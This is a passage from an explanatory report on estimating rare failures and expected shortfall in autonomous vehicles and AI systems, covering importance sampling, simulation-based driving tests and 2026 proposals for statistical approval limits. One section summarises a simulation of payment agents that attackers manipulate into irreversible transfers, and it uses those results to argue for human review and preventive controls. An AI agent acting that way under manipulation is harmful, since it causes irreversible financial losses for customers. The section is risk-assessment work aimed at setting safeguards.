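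The theory also suggests that the maximum is hard to estimate when there are many variables. For a smooth peak in N dimensions, it gives ξ = −2/N, or −0.004 when N is 500. The estimated maximum lies σ/|ξ| above the fitted location, which is 250σ in this case. If the fit gave ξ = −0.005 instead, the distance would be 200σ, so an error of only 0.001 in ξ would move the estimated maximum by 50σ.

Zanotta and colleagues call the certificate conditional because it holds only if the searches explored the region well enough. They test whether the results fit the assumed distribution, but a good fit does not prove that the searches reached the highest peak. A narrow peak that every search missed would have the same effect as the undetected pedestrian.

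### Training agents so that their tail can be forecast

If the shape of the tail makes extrapolation difficult, an engineer can try to change the system instead of the forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applies this approach to language models and to agents trained by trial and error. Its example is a chat model that wrongly complies with one request in 100 million. A test of a million requests would probably reveal no such failures, but about 100 would occur in ten billion requests after release.

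Estimates of severe failures from near misses can start from a forecasting method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each test input gets a risk score, such as a transformed probability that the model gives a harmful answer, so inputs that cause no failure still provide information. The forecaster plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fits a straight line and extends it to the number of inputs expected after release. A straight line corresponds to ξ = 0, for which the ES formula reduces to v + σ. The method forecasts the highest score rather than ES.

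Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first comes from random variation in the highest test scores and occurs even if the tail is exponential. The second comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too high if the tail is lighter than exponential and too low if it is heavier. The third comes from rare, risky kinds of input that occur after release but not in the test, which make the forecast too low. For real user prompts marked as toxic, they based the risk score on the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 language models they tried.

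One training method repeatedly splits a large set of tasks at random into a small test set and a large set that represents use after release. It forecasts the highest scores in the large set from the small one, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. Training could reduce this error by making the model more dangerous, so the method lets a task's score influence training only when the change would lower that score. A further training term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

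In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced risk or for correcting the forecast afterwards. A 60-fold reduction in squared error is a nearly 8-fold reduction in the error itself. Worst-case risk fell about as much as it did under training that only reduced risk, but the model's responses to ordinary prompts changed far less.

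In the other main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding rare traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance. It did better only when Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected both forecasts afterwards, reducing the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

A gentler version of the training, meant to change the model as little as possible, also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 others, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude before training and within 0.3 afterward. Schwarzer and Niekum chose that example because its initial error was large. Across 40 sets of prompts, the training reduced squared error by a median factor of 3.3.

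This approach can handle a rare kind of input that is missing from the regulator's small test if the developer's larger training set contains it. The main experiments tested this case. If neither set contains the input, the forecast can still be far too low. A regulator would also have to check the forecast on tasks that the developer had not used in training.

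## Finding rare failures in simulation

Extrapolating from near misses does not work for a failure that gives no warning. In a simulator, engineers can create the conditions for such a failure as often as they like. This makes failures more frequent than in the real world, but engineers can correct the estimated failure rate if they know how much more frequent they made each condition. This method, importance sampling, can replace millions of ordinary runs with a few thousand.

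### Weighting the runs

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 1,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those cases. All other trips are safe. The probability of failure is then one in 100,000 per trip, and 10,000 ordinary simulated trips have a 90% chance of containing no failure.

The engineers instead put a pedestrian in half of the runs and weight each run by the true probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation.

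| | Pedestrian steps out | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| True share of trips | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Simulated share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 50 | 0 |

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs, or 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is one in 100,000. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million trips to be as precise.

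Statisticians call the distribution of simulated conditions the proposal. An ideal proposal would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every run would then have a weight equal to the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to calculate it exactly. Engineers can only approximate this proposal, because constructing it requires already knowing the failure probability.

### From failure rate to expected shortfall

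Importance sampling is also a common remedy for the imprecision of ES estimates at small τ, as *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) notes. The weights carry over to ES because the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula needs only the average excess over z:

ES ≈ min over z of { z + Σ wᵢ max(Xᵢ − z, 0) / (nτ) }

Here wᵢ and Xᵢ are the weight and loss of run i, and n is the number of runs. The engineers can get the same result by sorting the runs from worst to best, as *Assessing asset-liability risk with neural networks* (2021) does, and adding up wᵢ/n until the total reaches τ. The loss at that point is the VaR, and the weighted average loss of the runs counted is the ES.

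Suppose that 45 of the 50 collisions cause harm of 10 and the other five cause harm of 100. Each collision represents a probability of 0.002/10,000, or two in ten million. At τ = 0.000005, the tail therefore contains the worst 25 runs, and the ES is (5 × 100 + 20 × 10)/25 = 28. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs to put 25 runs in the tail.

The standard error of this ES is about 8, or 29%, twice the relative error of the failure rate. Most of it comes from having only five severe collisions. A proposal that works well for estimating the failure rate can therefore work poorly for ES. Estimating ES well requires a proposal that favours severe failures, for example by making the car approach faster.

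*Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) presents an algorithm that automates the search for such a proposal distribution. The algorithm finds the conditions that produce moderately rare losses and extends the pattern to rarer ones. It needs only the loss from each run, so it works when the loss depends on a machine-learned model. It is less likely to help if the worst losses have a different cause from the moderately rare ones.

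### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose low sun also blinds the car's camera and causes a crash once in 50,000 trips, always without a pedestrian. The true failure probability is then three in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that none of the 5,000 runs without a pedestrian includes such a crash. If none does, the engineers still estimate one in 100,000, with an upper 95% limit of about 1.2 in 100,000.

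In most of the remaining tests, the camera fails once. The resulting crash has a weight of 1.998, so it raises the estimate to about 21 in 100,000. The average over many tests is correct, but a single test will probably give a figure far too low. The engineers can't detect this from the error bar, because they calculate it only from the failures they saw.

The average is also wrong if the proposal leaves out a dangerous condition. But including every condition is not always enough. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* (2008) warns that some proposals give estimates whose variance grows as the event becomes rarer, or is infinite.

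One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the true distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the true distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1−α). This allows them to prove an upper bound that holds with confidence 1−δ after n runs:

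failure probability ≤ m + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Here m is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term is under the root sign in the printed theorem, but it should be outside, as it is in the proof.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated drone that had to stay within height limits. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, their upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. The reference value, from 100 million ordinary runs, was 1.37%. They also tested a car's adaptive cruise control, which failed in about 1% of runs, so neither test involved a rare failure.

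For rare failures, the last term makes up most of the bound. In the pedestrian example, W is about 2, and at 95% confidence the last term alone is 0.0017, or 170 times the estimated failure probability. Lowering the bound to two in 100,000 would take about 1.8 million runs, while ordinary simulation would typically need about 600,000.

A better formula could reduce this drawback but not remove it. By the zero-failure formula, an unsuspected failure could still have a probability of up to six in 10,000 after 5,000 safe runs without a pedestrian. Importance sampling lets engineers measure the dangers they already suspect with few runs, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to rule out others.

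### Reaching a failure in stages

Subset simulation does not require a proposal chosen in advance. It reaches a rare failure through a chain of more frequent events:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary trips and find the loss that the worst 100 exceed.
2. Generate 900 more trips from those 100 by making small random changes to their conditions. Accept only changes that keep the loss above the threshold, using a rule that preserves the true proportions.
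3. Raise the threshold to the loss that the worst 100 of these 1,000 trips exceed, and repeat.

Each stage reaches an event a tenth as likely as the one before, so five stages, which take 4,600 runs in total, reach a probability of one in 100,000. The standard error would be about 21% if the trips were independent, but trips generated from one another are similar, so the real error is larger. The method also provides ES. At τ = 0.0001, the fourth threshold is the VaR, and the average loss of the trips beyond it is the ES.

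*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan et al., 2025) suggests subset simulation for failures that develop through a chain of events. It also mentions splitting, in which engineers copy a run that is heading towards failure and let each copy continue differently. Both methods need a loss that rises as failure approaches. If low sun makes a car's camera fail and causes a crash without any near miss, the search will move towards near misses with pedestrians and probably miss the camera failure.

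### Two driving experiments

On a real road, the conditions include every movement of every nearby vehicle, so a run's weight is the product of many ratios. If each of 100 independent steps contributes a ratio with a variance of 0.1, the product has a variance of about 14,000, and a few runs dominate the estimate. Two well-known experiments dealt with this problem in different ways.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a self-driving car and five other cars on 2 kilometres of California highway. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other cars. The random conditions included all the cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 network settings that determined how the other cars drove. The team simulated a batch of trips, shifted the proposal distribution towards the conditions that produced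 the most dangerous 1%, and repeated the process. They limited how far each setting could move to keep the importance weights stable. Under the final proposal, the other cars boxed in the self-driving car, and those behind it were 20% faster.

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For one event with a probability of roughly one in 100,000, it reduced the standard error after 100,000 runs from 14 to 9 per million. However, finding that proposal had taken the team 500,000 runs. For a second controller, which steered using camera images, it took only 20,000. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per 100,000 trips for this second controller, with standard errors. An event is dangerous if the time to collision falls to or below the threshold.

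| Threshold (seconds) | Importance sampling, 50,000 runs | Ordinary simulation, 50,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

Importance sampling gave the lower estimate in every row. This could be because the proposal distribution misses some dangerous events, or it could be chance, since all four rows come from the same runs. Importance sampling was also less precise at 0.25 seconds.

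In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of simulation needed by much more. Their simulated traffic behaves normally until a dangerous situation is possible. A neural network then determines whether a nearby vehicle makes a risky move, such as cutting in. Because the traffic is otherwise normal, most steps have a ratio of 1 and do not affect the weight. The team calls the method "dense" because it trains the network by reinforcement learning on only the critical moments. In one training experiment, this removed 99.3% of all time steps.

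On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed 91,000 tests on average to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. Crashes in the method's tests were 20,000 times as frequent as in normal traffic, but their unequal weights in the estimate cancelled most of that advantage. If every crash had had the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. On other simulated highways, with trips of up to 25 kilometres, ordinary simulation needed 940 to 2,300 times as many tests as the method.

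The weighted crash rate agreed with the result of 234 million ordinary simulated tests, which confirms the weighting but not the realism of the traffic. The team also found that the tests underestimated the crash rate when the network learned only from traffic it was controlling itself. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

They then tested a real car, running the open-source driving system Autoware, among virtual vehicles on two tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 117 tests at Mcity, the University of Michigan's track, and 156 at the other track. Ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million tests at each. But if the virtual traffic provokes a certain kind of crash in only 1% of tests, 117 tests have a 31% chance of missing it.

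### The 2026 assessment of Autoware

Members of the same group have since turned the method into a proposed third-party safety test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the test into two stages. The first checks basic skills in set scenarios. The second estimates the crash rate over whole trips by making the most dangerous nearby vehicle behave badly more often, then weighting the results to correct for this. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), published in October, reports the results for Autoware.

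Autoware passed 6 of 14 basic scenarios in simulation. It failed 79% of cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. In the second stage, it drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. A common cause was that it kept its right of way when another driver was clearly not going to yield. Autoware's developers also fixed a fault, found during the test, that had left the car stuck in a roundabout.

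Ordinary simulation would also have quickly found failures in a car that crashed once every 330 miles. A car as safe as a human driver would be harder to assess, because the test identifies the most dangerous vehicle by predicting how a human would respond in the car's place. It therefore does not target crashes that a human would avoid but the software would not.

The earlier track results at Mcity imply about 1.4 Autoware crashes per million tests. Even if each test covered only 100 metres, the crash rate per mile would be less than a hundredth of the 2026 rate. The software, routes and traffic models may all have differed, so the results do not necessarily conflict. A regulator who received both would still need to know how much of the difference came from the traffic model.

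The 2026 test also sorts crashes into four severity levels by the speed difference at impact. An engineer who assigned a harm value to each level could calculate expected shortfall from the same weighted runs.

### What a simulated failure rate rests on

He, Fan and colleagues divide the possible error in a simulated failure rate into three parts: random sampling error, differences between the simulated and real machine, and differences between the simulated and real environment. Importance sampling reduces only the sampling error. The "risk verification gap" described earlier is one attempt to limit the other two.

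The environment model must give the right frequency for each dangerous condition. In the pedestrian example, the engineers assumed that someone steps out on one trip in 1,000. If the true figure is one in 500, the failure probability doubles. Once the engineers know the right figure, they can recalculate the weights without repeating the simulation. They could do the same for another city if pedestrians there behave the same way.

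Rare conditions are the hardest to model accurately, because their estimated frequency depends on the assumed tail of the distribution. For a normally distributed quantity, *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) uses a standard proposal distribution that shifts the mean towards the danger and keeps the spread unchanged. Suppose a crash occurs if a driver's delay is more than 4.26 standard deviations above average. Under the normal distribution, the probability of this is one in 100,000. With the mean shifted to that threshold, about 500 runs give an estimate with a standard error of 10% of that probability. If the delay actually follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, the probability of a crash is about 135 times as high.

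Simulated road users must also behave realistically, including when they make mistakes. Liu and colleagues let each simulated driver occasionally ignore one of the six nearest vehicles, then adjusted the error rate to match crash statistics. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. Because they had fitted the model to crash data, this close match does not independently confirm its accuracy. Fitting the model to one city's crashes and predicting another's would be a stronger check. Even then, people may treat a driverless car differently from one with a driver, and O'Kelly and colleagues note that ordinary traffic recordings cannot show how.

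Realistic sensors can matter as much as realistic traffic, as the model racing car's results with different simulated scanners showed. Liu and colleagues bypassed the sensors and gave Autoware the true position of every object, both in simulation and in its track test. The estimated crash rate therefore leaves out every crash caused by the car failing to see something. They also tested a Tesla, using its own cameras, in ten staged encounters on the track, and it passed them all. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, passing them all would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than 26% of the time.

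None of these driving studies compared an automated car's simulated crash rate with its later record on public roads. The closest comparison discussed so far comes from the small navigation robot, whose collision rate was nearly five times as high in the laboratory as in simulation.

A company with a large fleet could make a better comparison by publishing a simulated crash rate before it releases new software, then checking it against the software's actual crash rate on the road. At the human rate of about three crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about 300 crashes in 100 million miles, enough to measure the real rate to within about 11%. Fatal crashes are too rare to check this way.

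## Proposals of 2026 for statistical approval of AI systems

Laws on AI often require developers to control risk without stating how much risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes to fill this gap with a certificate modelled on aviation's failure-rate limits. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies. The developer would calculate a statistical upper bound on the system's failure probability, and the system would pass if the bound was within the limit. The proposal does not use expected shortfall (ES), but two later papers do. One sets an ES limit for AI agents that handle payments, and the other accepts ES only where good data support it.

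### A certificate for failure probability

The certificate relies on RoMA, a tool for neural networks that sort inputs into categories, such as images with and without a pedestrian. The tool estimates how often small random disturbances, such as scratches on a camera lens, make the network confidently choose the wrong category. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, test one image at a time:

1. Take an image and make about 1,000 copies, each with small random changes to its pixels.
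2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong category.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation and check again. If the second check fails, stop without a result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation of the scores to calculate the probability that a score exceeds a threshold, such as 60%.

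In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated failure probability is about 4%. Levy and Katz fit a distribution because failures are usually too rare to count directly in a sample of practical size.

A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a sample of images from one category and averages the results. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tried it on 100 images from each of ten categories, such as aeroplanes and cats. The average failure probability ranged from 0.09% to 0.48% across categories. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true one, and allowed an error of five percentage points. Even for the best category, the test could therefore rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

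Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an automatic emergency braking system that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They divide this allowance among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. The developer multiplies the failure probability in each condition by how often the condition occurs, and the sum of these products must stay within the limit. For example, if scratches affect one hour in 1,000, a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷ in those hours uses 40% of the allowance.

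They call the example a proof of concept, but they give no measured failure rate, number of images or certified bound. The units also differ, because RoMA gives a probability per disturbed image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 in an hour. One wrong image would not usually stop a car from braking, so the developer would need to know how long errors last. The example also covers only missed pedestrians. Unnecessary braking, the hazard in the ISO 21448 example, would need a separate test on images without pedestrians.

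### How far the certificate can be trusted

gRoMA skips every image that the network misclassifies before any disturbance, and Levy and Perl keep this rule in their braking example. The network in the gRoMA test got 6.3% of its ordinary test images wrong, far more than the failure rates that the tool reported. A braking system that missed one pedestrian in 20 in clear conditions could therefore still get a nearly perfect score.

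Assuming a normal distribution causes further problems at very low failure rates. To meet a limit of one in a billion, the threshold must be six standard deviations above the mean score. The largest of 1,000 scores is usually only a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the sample cannot show whether the distribution is normal at six. If one disturbance in 10,000 hits a weak spot in the network and always causes a confident error, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the weak spot. The tool could then report a failure probability of one in a billion when the true figure is 100,000 times as high. Even if the scores were exactly normal, a sample of 1,000 would give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 5 failures in a billion.

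Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact failure probability. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) computed the exact probabilities by dividing all possible inputs into safe and unsafe regions. This method finished on only six small networks, whose failure probabilities ranged from about 11% to 95%. Counting such common failures in a few thousand samples would have been about as accurate as RoMA. An error of one percentage point is 10 million times as large as a failure probability of one in a billion. RoMA estimated failure probabilities of 1% to 3% for five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but the exact method did not finish on any of them within 24 hours.

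Levy and Perl describe the reliance on a normal distribution as the most critical threat to their method. They accept that its guarantee fails if the scores are not normally distributed, and that a sample may miss a narrow weak spot and so lead them to certify an unsafe system. They reply in part that the estimates can still be accurate. In a test of two language models that judged whether sentences were positive or negative, typing errors produced scores that were not normal even after the transformation. RoMA still estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of the judgements would stay correct, close to the exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. However, failures were common in this test, at a rate of about 6%.

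They also suggest two remedies. The developer can test every possible input, which is rarely practical, or narrow the certified conditions until the scores are normal and declare the rest uncertified. For the language models, this could mean replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. With that change, the scores were normal for 75% to 82% of sentences. But users would still make typing errors, and a car cannot avoid glare just because its scores in glare are not normal. Narrowing the conditions after seeing the data also undermines the first stage, in which the authority fixes those conditions in advance.

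Hoeffding's inequality does not solve the problem. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use it to calculate in advance how many images a limit of one in a billion requires at 99% confidence, but they do not give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ even if RoMA finds no risk of failure for any image. At a million images a second, the test would take 73,000 years. The zero-failure formula requires only 4.6 billion trials. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and that a test based on it may reject safe systems.

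gRoMA reduced the number of images needed by assuming that the scores of different images lie within five standard deviations of their average, which again relies on the normal distribution. In the original RoMA test, aeroplane images had an average score of 99.1% and a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A normal distribution with those figures would put about 43% of the scores above 100%, which is impossible.

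Even a valid certificate would limit only the probability of failure, not its severity. The developer could correct this by also multiplying each condition's failure probability by the average harm of a failure under that condition, which would turn the sum into the mean harm. Such failures are far rarer than any practical tail fraction, so limiting the mean harm would be equivalent to limiting ES.

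Levy and Perl argue that their certificate would fit the European Union's AI Act. Articles 9 and 15 require providers of high-risk systems to manage risk and document robustness, but don't set a failure rate or prescribe a test. An independent body could check a certificate by repeating the test, without access to the network's internal settings. This is an advantage over a written description of the developer's procedures, but any statistical test with a published limit would have it too. The braking example fits the Act poorly, because Article 2 leaves most AI in approved vehicles to separate vehicle legislation.

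### An ES limit for AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee take severity into account in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (August 2026). They work for the Federal Reserve, but the views in the paper are their own. The paper is about AI agents, models that can take actions such as making payments, often without a person approving each one.

Nagaraj and Lee ask which combinations of safeguards would reduce an agent's risk to an acceptable level. They set separate ES limits for financial loss, data exposure and rule breaches, because there is no agreed way to convert one into another. They also limit the probability of an irreversible catastrophe to one in 1,000 customer sessions. The "acceptance set" contains every distribution of harm that meets all these limits.

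The simulation covered 500,000 sessions, each with 12 steps at which the agent could do harm. In 3% of sessions, an attacker manipulates the agent. In those sessions, the chance of a harmful financial action rises from 0.4% to 18% per step, the recoverable share of the loss falls from 85% to 25%, and each action affects more accounts or systems. Some harmful actions are irreversible transfers, with a median size of $80,000.

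Without safeguards, the 99% value-at-risk (VaR) was about $17,000 per session, and the 99% ES, with τ = 0.01, was about $166,000. The limit was $2,500, so the agent failed on both measures. Nagaraj and Lee then added human review and ways of reversing harmful actions. With about one unit of each safeguard, VaR fell below the limit, so a firm that used VaR would have approved the agent, but ES levelled off above the limit.

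The average loss was $1,775 per session. The ES of $166,000 means that the worst 1% of sessions contributed about $1,660 of this. ES was therefore close to the mean divided by the tail fraction τ, as it is whenever failures are rarer than τ. The $2,500 ES limit allows the worst 1% of sessions to add only $25 to the average loss, so a limit of about $25 on the mean would have given much the same result.

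### Why the limit requires prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove that an agent cannot meet some limits without a preventive control, which makes an action impossible. For example, the firm could withhold permission for external transfers. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p per session and costs at least θ, and that neither review nor reversal can reduce its cost or probability. Then, however well the firm controls other losses,

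ES ≥ θ × min(1, p/τ)

With θ = $50,000, p = 0.0059 and τ = 0.01, ES is at least about $30,000, or 12 times the limit. In the simulation, the catastrophic losses alone gave an ES of about $148,000, because many transfers were much larger than $50,000. To meet the ES limit, the preventive control had to remove about 99% of the catastrophic loss, whereas the separate limit on the probability of a catastrophe required only 90%.

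Nagaraj and Lee assume in their proof that human review cannot stop an irreversible action, and they acknowledge that the result weakens if it can. If reviewers blocked 90% of these transfers, the lower bound would fall to about $3,000 and the simulated figure to about $15,000, both still above the limit. Reviewers would have to block about 98% to bring the simulated figure down to $2,500.

In the first simulation, reviewers could block transfers but could handle only a limited number of alerts at once. At best, about 660 catastrophes per million sessions still got through. Even at the median size of $80,000, the ES would be about $5,300. The case for prevention therefore does not depend entirely on the assumption, but it also depends on the chosen limit and on figures that Nagaraj and Lee describe as illustrative.

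A regulator could use the formula to reject a design before any testing, but would need an estimate of p. Past frequencies are a poor guide because attackers adapt to defences. Nagaraj and Lee partly allow for this by requiring the agent to meet its limits in five scenarios, one of which doubles the rate of attacks. They left out a coordinated attack that made everything moderately worse at once, because it would cost the attacker too much, although they consider it the most realistic threat. Under an earlier set of safeguards, that attack had caused the agent to break every limit.

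Approving agents one at a time would also miss faults they share. In the simulation, a fleet of 256 independent agents needed a buffer of $153 per agent to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level. When all 256 used the same underlying model, the buffer rose to $782 per agent.

### Stress scenarios in place of ES

In November, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposed Risk-Based Evaluability Design, a procedure for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards. Evaluators may report VaR or ES only where a defensible loss distribution exists, so an ES calculated from Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative figures would not count as evidence. Without such a distribution, evaluators describe a severe but plausible event, such as the failure of a component that several safeguards share, and assess whether the organisation could withstand the loss.

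A scenario does not need a probability, so evaluators can examine an $80,000 transfer without guessing how often attackers would succeed. They need at least one scenario for every severe or irreversible consequence, even when the average loss is low. But they must judge for themselves whether a loss distribution is defensible and how severe a plausible event should be. A developer could choose a mild scenario, just as it could choose a favourable safety margin.

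Srivastava also uses the simple definition of ES, the average of losses at or above VaR. This definition badly understates ES when failures are rarer than τ, so R-BED would need the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula before being used for rare failures.

For failure rates, evaluators fix a threshold before testing and compare it with an upper confidence bound. If the bound is too high because there were too few tests, the claim is "unresolved", which does not count as safe. Srivastava gives an invented example of a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A check on the company's server must block refunds above a set limit, with a failure rate of at most 10%. No refund above the limit got through in 25 forced attempts, but the upper bound was 13.7%, so the claim was unresolved. After the developers added an independent check, 60 attempts without a failure lowered the bound to 6%, and the claim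 passed.

The agent still did not qualify for full deployment, because no data from realistic use showed that it never completed an unauthorised refund. Instead, it could handle 5% of customer requests for 30 days. Such a limited trial lets an organisation collect the missing data while restricting the harm. The 10% threshold was suitable only for a trial of this kind, and meeting a threshold of 0.1% would have required 2,995 attempts without a failure.

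Srivastava also proposes a rule for how much test evidence remains valid after a software update, a question that also arose with Waymo's driving record. Each test result lists the components it depends on. A major change to a critical component invalidates the result, while a minor change requires a new test. Changes to unrelated components have no effect. This would save work on a system with many separate parts. For a learned controller, nearly every driving test depends critically on the network, so a major retraining would still invalidate nearly all the earlier driving results.

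Srivastava states that nobody has validated the framework in practice. The refund example shows that evaluators can apply the rules consistently to invented data, but not that the rules lead to better decisions.

### Who sets the limit, and what happens without enough data

The proposals differ most in how they treat missing evidence.

| | Levy and Perl | Nagaraj and Lee | Srivastava |
|---|---|---|---|
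| Who sets the limit | A public authority | The firm's risk officers for each type of harm; its board, lawyers or a regulator for catastrophes | The organisation that deploys the system |
| What passes | An upper bound on the failure probability within the limit | ES within every limit in the worst attack scenario, and few enough catastrophes | Upper bounds within thresholds fixed in advance, tested safeguards and stress scenarios |
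| Too few data | No certificate if the scores are not normal, unless the developer narrows the conditions or tests every input | No rule; the firm must assume the missing figures | The claim is unresolved, which blocks full deployment if the consequences are severe |
| Treatment of severity | None | ES | Stress scenarios, or ES where data allow |

Only Levy and Perl would give the organisation that wants to use the system no say in the limit. Srivastava has the clearest rule for missing data. A regulator could combine the two proposals by publishing its own limit and treating an unresolved claim as a failure. It could then use Nagaraj and Lee's formula to identify designs that need a preventive control no matter how many tests they pass.

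Another November proposal limits average harm. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define risk as expected harm and divide a fixed risk budget among a system's data, hardware and models. This budget does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones with the same average, but it does not require estimating a separate tail measure.

Levy and Perl wrote in April 2026 that no major jurisdiction had yet set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. The European Union's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for automated vehicles comes close, but it is only indicative. In banking, American regulators have moved away from a common standard for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee base their approval process on the regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, which requires independent checks before a bank relies on a model. The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026, and Srivastava points out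 that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. It gives banks no figure to start from in setting an ES limit for a payment agent.

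## How a regulator could set up and run an expected shortfall test

A regulator could build a pass/fail test from parts of existing rules and methods. As in aviation, the regulator would publish the limit rather than let the manufacturer choose it. It could use the Caltech formula to bound expected shortfall (ES) from a limited number of runs. As in the bank rule, it could also have an approved fallback ready for systems that fail the test.

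### A test for a braking controller

Suppose the regulator wants to test a controller for emergency braking. Each run is one emergency drawn from the approved operating domain. The loss ranges from 0, for a stop with plenty of room, to 1, for the worst collision on the regulator's scale. Any loss above 0.2 means the car hit something. The regulator requires 95% confidence that the average loss in the worst 1% of emergencies (ES at τ = 0.01) is at most 0.3.

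If a share ε of emergencies ends in a collision, ES is at most 0.2 + (ε/0.01) × 0.8. This bound equals 0.3 when ε is 0.00125, so the manufacturer has to show that no more than one emergency in 800 ends in a collision. By the zero-failure formula, that takes about 3 × 800 = 2,400 runs without a collision.

The regulator must fix the number of runs and the pass mark of 0.2 in advance. The pass mark affects which controllers can pass. Suppose a controller bumps the obstacle lightly in its worst 1% of runs, with a loss of 0.25 in each. Its ES of 0.25 meets the limit, but about 24 of its 2,400 runs would exceed 0.2, so it would almost certainly fail. With a pass mark of 0.25 it would pass, but the test would need 4,500 runs.

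### False passes and false failures

The hardest unsafe controller to catch is one that usually does well but occasionally has the worst possible collision. If its loss is 1 in an average of one run in 800 and 0.2 in the rest, its ES is exactly 0.3, and it has a 5% chance of completing 2,400 runs without a collision. If it collides twice as often, its ES is 0.4 and its chance of passing drops to 0.25%.

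Safe controllers can also fail the test. A controller that exceeds 0.2 once in 10,000 runs has an ES of at most 0.208, but a 21% chance of at least one collision in 2,400 runs. The regulator can make false failures rarer by running a longer test and allowing a few collisions, as in the carmakers' distance test. Every version of the test in the table has a false-pass rate of at most 5%.

| Collisions allowed | Runs | False failures at one collision in 10,000 runs | False failures at one collision in 2,000 runs |
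|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 | 21% | 70% |
| 1 | 3,800 | 6% | 57% |
| 2 | 5,040 | 1.5% | 46% |
| 5 | 8,410 | 0.02% | 25% |

Food inspectors face the same choice when they sample a batch. FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)* calls the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Inspectors typically set these at 10% and 5%, which protects producers more strictly than consumers. A safety regulator would probably do the opposite, but it should still state both figures. To keep the chance of failing a controller that averages one collision in 10,000 runs to no more than 5%, it would have to allow two collisions in 5,040 runs.

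FAO also warns that the producer's risk grows with the number of characteristics that inspectors check. If a car had to pass five separate tests of this kind, each with a 21% chance of a false failure, a safe car would fail at least one of them about 70% of the time.

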